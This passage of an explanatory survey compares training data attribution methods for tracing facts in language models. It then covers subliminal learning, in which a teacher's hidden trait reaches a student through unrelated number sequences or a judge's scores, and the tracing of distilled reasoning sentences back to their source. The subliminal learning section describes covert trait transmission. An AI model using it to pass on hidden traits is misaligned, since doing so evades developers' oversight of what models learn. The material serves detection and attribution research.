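RepSim did worse than gradient cosine with both small models but nearly matched it with the largest. Other gradient methods did worse with the largest model, and one that used unscaled gradients found only 22.6%. The study therefore doesn't show that gradients are generally better than hidden states for tracing facts. It also shows that BM25's earlier lead depended heavily on shared names.

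### Tests with invented facts

A model can only have learned an invented fact from the documents the researchers wrote. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used this for a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that taught two kinds of invented fact: functions that always return the same value, and arbitrary rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of these documents.

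The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured what fraction of those documents appeared in a method's top $N$. For the functions, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90% when each fact had one document and under 10% when each had 50. Adding distractors, documents worded like the test question but about another function, reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. RepSim was weak throughout. BM25 did well because each function had a unique name and each rule had distinctive words.

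By examining the scores of individual tokens, Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the gradient methods' poor results. One is the usual training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

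The usual loss multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. This factor leaves 80% of the gradient when $p=0.2$, but only 1% when $p=0.99$. Tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute very little to the gradient, which is another form of saturation. The new loss uses the log-odds directly, which removes the factor.

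The other problem is that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, so an average over all its tokens mostly reflects irrelevant text. The researchers instead averaged each document's ten highest token scores. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing only the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across all settings, the combination improved six methods by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points.

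They then tested the new loss on the real facts from the 2022 benchmark. They removed the documents that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy fell. With TRAK, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 8% under the old loss and 40% under the new one. With EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. This is stronger evidence than the scores on invented facts because it shows that the model's answers depended on the removed documents.

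### Why the results conflict

How BM25 compared with other methods in these studies depended mostly on whether the researchers left distinctive words in place. It did well with real names and with CATT's unique function names, and poorly when names varied or when Jiao and colleagues replaced them. Invented facts also make it hard to distinguish documents that support an output from documents the output depends on, because only the documents that state such a fact could have taught it. BM25 can find all of those documents by matching a name, but this doesn't show that it could find the source of a belief that no single document states.

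The results for hidden states are harder to reconcile, because they were nearly perfect on invented facts in 2022 and weak in 2026. Akyürek and colleagues averaged over tokens and chose the best layers, while Yu and colleagues used only the last token in the final layer. That token's hidden state may reflect how a document ends more than the fact it teaches. This difference in method is a likely explanation, but nobody has run both versions on the same test.

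A tracing method that looks reliable on a few hundred documents may be useless on a real training set. When Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test of TRAK with about 300 distractors per query, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, this fell to 0.001.

RepSim did better on tasks where any document of the right kind counted as a match, such as another unsafe conversation. Finding the source of a fact requires picking out a few particular documents from many similar ones.

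### Checking influence functions by removing the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without selected parts of the training data to see what influence functions detect. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of its two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common.

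For the model trained on Wikipedia, filtering lowered accuracy on the facts in the corpus by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on unfiltered text correctly answered 261 questions that the filtered model got wrong. Filtering also improved some answers. With sentences about Warsaw removed, for example, the model was less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. The filter may have missed some mentions of the facts, but a model can also infer a fact from related ones, so an answer may depend on many documents and not on any single one.

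The researchers next applied influence functions to the facts that the filtered model had failed to learn. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Sentences that mention one entity may still be relevant, because repeated mentions of Paris can make the model more likely to answer "Paris". Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, because scaling every gradient to length 1 gives extra weight to a name in a short text.

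Grammar gave better results for some patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100% by matching the pronoun. These percentages come from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect version, which an investigator usually doesn't have. The study also trained only one model per condition, so some differences could be due to chance.

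### How far the methods agree

If embedding similarity is a good substitute for gradients, the two should rank training documents similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, external encoders or word overlap. For each combination of task and model, the researchers scored 1,000 random training documents.

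The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The two external encoders agreed well with each other, but the gradient methods often gave different rankings from one another. These broad patterns held across models and tasks.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only methods of the same type consistently predicted each other more than 75% of the time. Across types, only word overlap and external encoders predicted each other more than 65% of the time. They suggest that agreement on pairs of documents may explain why methods with uncorrelated rankings have performed about equally well on practical tasks.

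This explanation has a problem. On any one query, agreement on random pairs and rank correlation measure nearly the same thing, and uncorrelated rankings agree on about half the pairs. The prediction test, however, fits a new weight for every query, and that weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would pass it perfectly. If predictability is high but the average correlation is low, the two methods may therefore agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others.

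These comparisons don't show which method is right, because the study included no retraining. They do show that it is risky to shortlist training documents by embedding similarity and then apply gradients only to the shortlist, since the first step could discard the documents that the gradients would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could try several methods and report only whichever supports their claim. Anyone judging such a claim should ask which other methods were tried and what they found.

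### Training an encoder to predict influence

The strongest case for embeddings comes from an encoder trained on the results of retraining. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, call their method AirRep. They began with GTE-Small, an ordinary text encoder with 30 million parameters, and trained it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of 1,000 training examples. The full procedure used 10,000 subsets.
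2. Fine-tune a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each subset.
3. Measure each copy's loss on a set of test examples.
4. Adjust the encoder so that, for each test example, subsets that led to a lower loss get a higher score.

To score a subset $S$ for a test example $x$, AirRep compares their embeddings and gives more weight to the training examples $z_i$ that match $x$ most strongly:

$$f(x,S)=\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\sum_i\alpha_i\,\text{Enc}(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\text{Enc}(z_i)|}}{\sum_j e^{|\text{Enc}(x)\cdot\text{Enc}(z_j)|}}$$

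If one example in a group of ten scores 4 and the others score 0, a plain average would be 0.4, but this formula gives 3.4, so a single useful example can give the group a high score even when the others are irrelevant.

Sun and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score, which here is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses over 100 new subsets. The table gives averages over four datasets, multiplied by 100.

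| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.9 |
| GTE-Small before this training | 7.7 |
| LoGra, the best gradient method tested | 18.5 |
| AirRep without the weighting | 19.8 |
| AirRep | 26.2 |

The small encoder predicted almost nothing until it was given information about the effects of training a language model, and then it beat the best gradient method. AirRep was also about 80 times faster than LoGra and needed about a fiftieth of the storage. An encoder trained on results from a 0.5-billion-parameter model still did about as well as the best gradient methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

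A score of 26.2 is a correlation of only 0.26, and the test measures what AirRep was trained to predict. AirRep had less of an advantage on other tests. It chose training data about as well as gradient methods did. It correctly matched safe examples with safe ones and unsafe with unsafe 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the original encoder, possibly because AirRep's training data contained no harmful text.

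AirRep requires substantial computation up front, although a smaller version made up for it after about 475,000 documents. Sun and colleagues tested the method only on fine-tuning, where repeating the training thousands of times is feasible. No one could build the same set of results by repeatedly training a large model from scratch.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these sequences sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, or answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

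No encoder would link the student's answer about cats to "845, 778, 982" by meaning, and BM25 would find no shared words. To establish that the answer depends on the numbers, researchers can train a second student on numbers that the same teacher generated without the instruction about cats. If only the first student prefers cats, the instruction must have influenced it through the numbers. Removing one sequence would probably change nothing, so the test has to replace the whole dataset.

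According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. The same numbers would therefore affect one student and not another, so a reader could not predict the effect by comparing only the texts. The training method may matter too, since the title of the earlier paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

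*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote the numbers, the effect on the student nearly disappeared, even though the teacher's prompt still contained the instruction. When they replaced the instruction with the direction, the numbers still passed the trait on. These results are good evidence that the direction carries the trait.

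The student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher told to prefer one thing, such as the color emerald, can make a student more likely to name a related thing. An investigator who looks only for the teacher's trait could miss the influence.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on its own outputs rather than a teacher's. A second model acts as judge and scores the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A hidden trait in the judge can still reach the student through which outputs the judge prefers, even though the student wrote all the training text. Tracing the trait therefore requires a record of the scores and which model assigned them.

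Similarity can still help if the investigator compares something other than texts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the traits a student model acquired by comparing the change in its weights with directions that represent words in the base model. An investigator can use this to find out what the student learned without seeing the training data, but would still need other records to find out where the data came from.

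### Did a sentence come from the teacher or the student?

Developers often train a small model (the student) on reasoning traces written by a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) investigates which sentences in the student's traces on new problems come from the teacher and which come from the student as it was before distillation.

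They considered having the teacher and the distilled model each write the next sentence and comparing the results. They rejected this because it would take too many runs and because the similarity of two sentences is hard to judge accurately. Instead, they give the distilled model's finished trace to all three models and calculate the probability that each assigns to every sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they use the geometric mean, so that long sentences don't score lower just for being long:

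$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

If all three probabilities are nearly equal, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise, it belongs to the teacher or the original student, whichever has a clearly higher probability. If those two probabilities are close, the sentence is "boosted", which normally means both models could already write it and distillation made it more likely. The table uses invented probabilities and counts a difference above 0.10 as clear.

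| Teacher | Original student | Distilled model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Teacher |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Student |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 | Boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied this to three distilled models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the total. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the model analyzes the question and plans. In one model, LIMO-v2, correct answers had more teacher sentences early on and more boosted ones later. In two smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation can also strengthen unhelpful behavior.

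Comparing a sentence's probability under the original student and the distilled model is better evidence of origin than similarity, because the original student is the same model without the distillation. If the original student gives a sentence a probability of 0.20 and the distilled model gives it 0.75, distillation made that sentence more likely in that context. Distillation also made the boosted sentence in the table more likely, raising its probability from 0.38 to 0.80. The label "boosted" means that the student could already produce the sentence, and doesn't rule out influence from the teacher's data.

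The label "teacher" can also be wrong. Suppose the teacher assigns a sentence a probability of 0.70, while the original student and the distilled model both assign it 0.20. The rule would attribute the sentence to the teacher even though distillation didn't make it more likely. Comparing the distilled model with the original student first would reveal the error. A different teacher might also assign the sentence 0.70, so the label doesn't identify which model wrote the training data.

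The three models are also given the same earlier sentences, all written by the distilled model, so the probabilities measure only a direct effect. Once a trace opens with a plan learned from the teacher, the original student may assign the next steps high probability, and the method will label them shared or boosted. Without distillation, the student might never have written that plan or reached those steps. Having the original student write whole traces from the question alone would show how often it reaches such steps on its own.
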